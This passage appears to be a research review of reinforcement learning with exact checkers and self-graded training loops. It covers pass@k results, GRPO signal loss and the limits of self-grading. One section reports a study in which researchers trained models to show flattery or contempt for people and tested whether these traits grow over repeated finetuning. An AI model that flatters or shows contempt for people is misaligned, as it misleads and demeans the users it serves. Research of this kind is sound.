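Strozzi's result resembles an earlier one from much larger reinforcement learning experiments. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with exact checks on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over the course of training on 2,000 competition problems.

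| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | 256 attempts, training problems | One attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. The original models were mostly not guessing. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the original model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

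Making the trained model's output more random did not let it solve the lost problems again, so lower variety explains only part of the loss. Training on a stronger model's reasoning raised performance at every number of attempts, but this method brings in outside knowledge.

ProRL (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Strozzi's summary, it trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model that the researchers periodically replaced. Pass@k rose at every *k*, and the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training. Strozzi cautions that an apparent zero can result from too little testing. In the text-transformation experiment, the only kinds of task that scored zero were those with five or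 fewer examples in the test.

That objection carries less weight against *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which trained a vision-language model to navigate mazes. On longer mazes with several turns, the original model failed every one of up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. Training extended what the model could solve, but the improvement faded on mazes with at least eight steps and four turns.

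### Why new solutions are hard to reinforce

Two papers from June 2026 help explain why ordinary training enables models to solve so few problems they couldn't solve before. The method they study samples a small group of answers to each problem, often eight, and rewards the correct ones.

If even one of the eight answers is correct, pass@256 has almost no room to rise. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model with a one-in-eight success rate is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but the model can already solve it.

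When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the model could gain a new ability by learning to solve it, but the usual update provides no training signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show this with the GRPO formula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. When every reward is 0, no answer differs from the group's average, so the problem drops out of the update.

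Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over a set of maths problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average accuracy on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

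Some of this turnover is chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will succeed at least once in 256 attempts only about 40% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0. If the update doesn't subtract the group's average, this makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for untried ones. The method still needed an exact checker to establish that the attempts had failed.

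Cai and colleagues extended their models' abilities more directly. In each of three rounds, they found the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The two methods also used different training problems, so the worked solutions may not account for all of the gain. But they did provide examples where the model had no successes of its own to learn from.

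The length of training doesn't settle the dispute either. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. ProRL's results fit that, but in Chen and colleagues' run, the model became able to solve new problems early and the losses grew later. Training seems to widen a model's abilities when something keeps it producing rare answers, such as varied tasks, a focus on failed problems or a teacher.

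The positive results in this dispute all rely on exact checks, so they don't show that a self-graded loop can produce similar results. Pushing a model towards rare answers could be riskier without such checks, since some answers are rare because they are wrong, and the grader may be unable to tell which ones.

### Loops that grade themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* described an early loop in which a model graded itself. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested a similar loop on puzzles with exact solutions. In each puzzle, every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who does which from their statements.

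Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. It accepted an answer if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable, rejected it if at least 60% were unfavourable, and discarded the rest. Training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Qi and colleagues varied the 60% threshold in later rounds. The model trained only on puzzles with two or three people but was tested on puzzles with up to eight. The table shows the best result for each number of rounds, along with two runs that used exact solutions instead of the model's verdicts.

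| Training | All puzzles | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 62.0% | 10.3% | 78.0% |
| One self-graded round | 40.7% | 70.9% | 17.5% | 77.4% |
| Two self-graded rounds | 43.3% | 74.2% | 20.3% | 78.2% |
| Three self-graded rounds | 44.1% | 75.2% | 19.7% | 78.8% |
| One round with exact solutions | 46.6% | 78.4% | 21.4% | not given |
| One self-graded round, then one with exact solutions | 53.2% | 82.4% | 30.2% | not given |

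The self-graded loop clearly improved single answers, and the improvement carried over to harder puzzles. But the gains over three rounds were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, shrinking by more than two-thirds each round. If they kept shrinking at that rate, accuracy would level off at about 44.5%. The share of puzzles solved in 32 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that the model mostly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. Replacing the second self-graded round with a round of exact checks raised accuracy by 12.5 points instead of 2.6, so the model could have improved much more than it did by grading itself.

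Even the small gain in the third round depended on outside information. Qi and colleagues tried four acceptance thresholds in that round and reported the best. The other three gave 40.4% to 42.6%, all below the 43.3% from the second round. A developer without gold labels would not have known which threshold to choose, or that stopping after two rounds was safer than running a third with a threshold picked at random.

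The loop improved its grader. In a test of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers to training puzzles, the untrained judge accepted 21 of the wrong answers, and the judge after one round accepted 9. It also accepted 31 of the correct answers, up from 26. Compounding requires this kind of improvement, and the result counts against the view that a model's grading errors must persist or grow. Yet the policy's gains shrank quickly. The judge may also have had more room to improve than a judge of research summaries would, because an answer to these puzzles can be checked against every statement.

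Qi and colleagues also had the model criticize and revise its own answers. One revision corrected 27 of 100 answers from the 4-billion-parameter model but made 12 correct answers wrong. Training on such revisions didn't improve a 1-billion-parameter model, but it raised a 12-billion-parameter model from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with exact solutions. This is the study's strongest result for self-grading, and it suggests that the gap may narrow for more capable models. But the result comes from a single round, so it doesn't show whether the gains would build up. The comparison with exact solutions also used no revisions, so it may understate what exact checks could achieve.

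The gains were smaller on more general reasoning problems. One self-graded round raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.8% to 77.4%, and three rounds raised it to 78.3%. Its pass@32 went from 93.8% to 94.0%. Doubling the self-generated training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs slightly lowered accuracy on two of the other tests.

### Whether biases grow from round to round

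The second run in the model of the loop assumed that shared errors increase every round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether behavioural traits also increase with repeated training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers trained models to show one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained a series of new models, each on the outputs of the one before. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait.

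When each new model started from the same original weights and imitated its predecessor's text, the traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs where models imitated free-form documents. In the chat experiments, the researchers repeated one case in which superstitious optimism had grown, changing only the random seeds after the first model, and it grew in none of the ten repeats. Where traits did grow under imitation, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of emojis.

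Preference training, by contrast, made traits grow reliably under a wide range of settings, and the responses often stayed coherent. The preferred responses came from the latest model, the rejected ones came from the original model, and each round continued from the latest weights. When rounds instead restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

So training a model on its own outputs doesn't necessarily make its errors compound. A loop that only imitates selected answers might stay close to the first run in the table, with its shared errors roughly constant. The second run is more plausible for a loop that keeps updating the same weights with rewards or preferences, as Qi and colleagues' loop did. They stopped after three rounds, which may be too few to reveal growth, since Roe and colleagues looked for it from the fourth round onwards.

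Two differences limit the comparison. Roe and colleagues decided in advance to always favour the newer model, whereas a grader could penalise a trait that became too strong. They also measured traits rather than factual errors. A habit of calling every result "promising" resembles those traits, but a misread hazard ratio may spread differently.

Restarting from the original weights is an easy precaution that needs no gold labels. A developer can let the latest policy generate and grade the data, then train a fresh copy of the original model on it. In every round, the fresh copy must relearn earlier gains from that data, so restarting could also slow the growth of useful skills. Roe and colleagues did not measure this effect.
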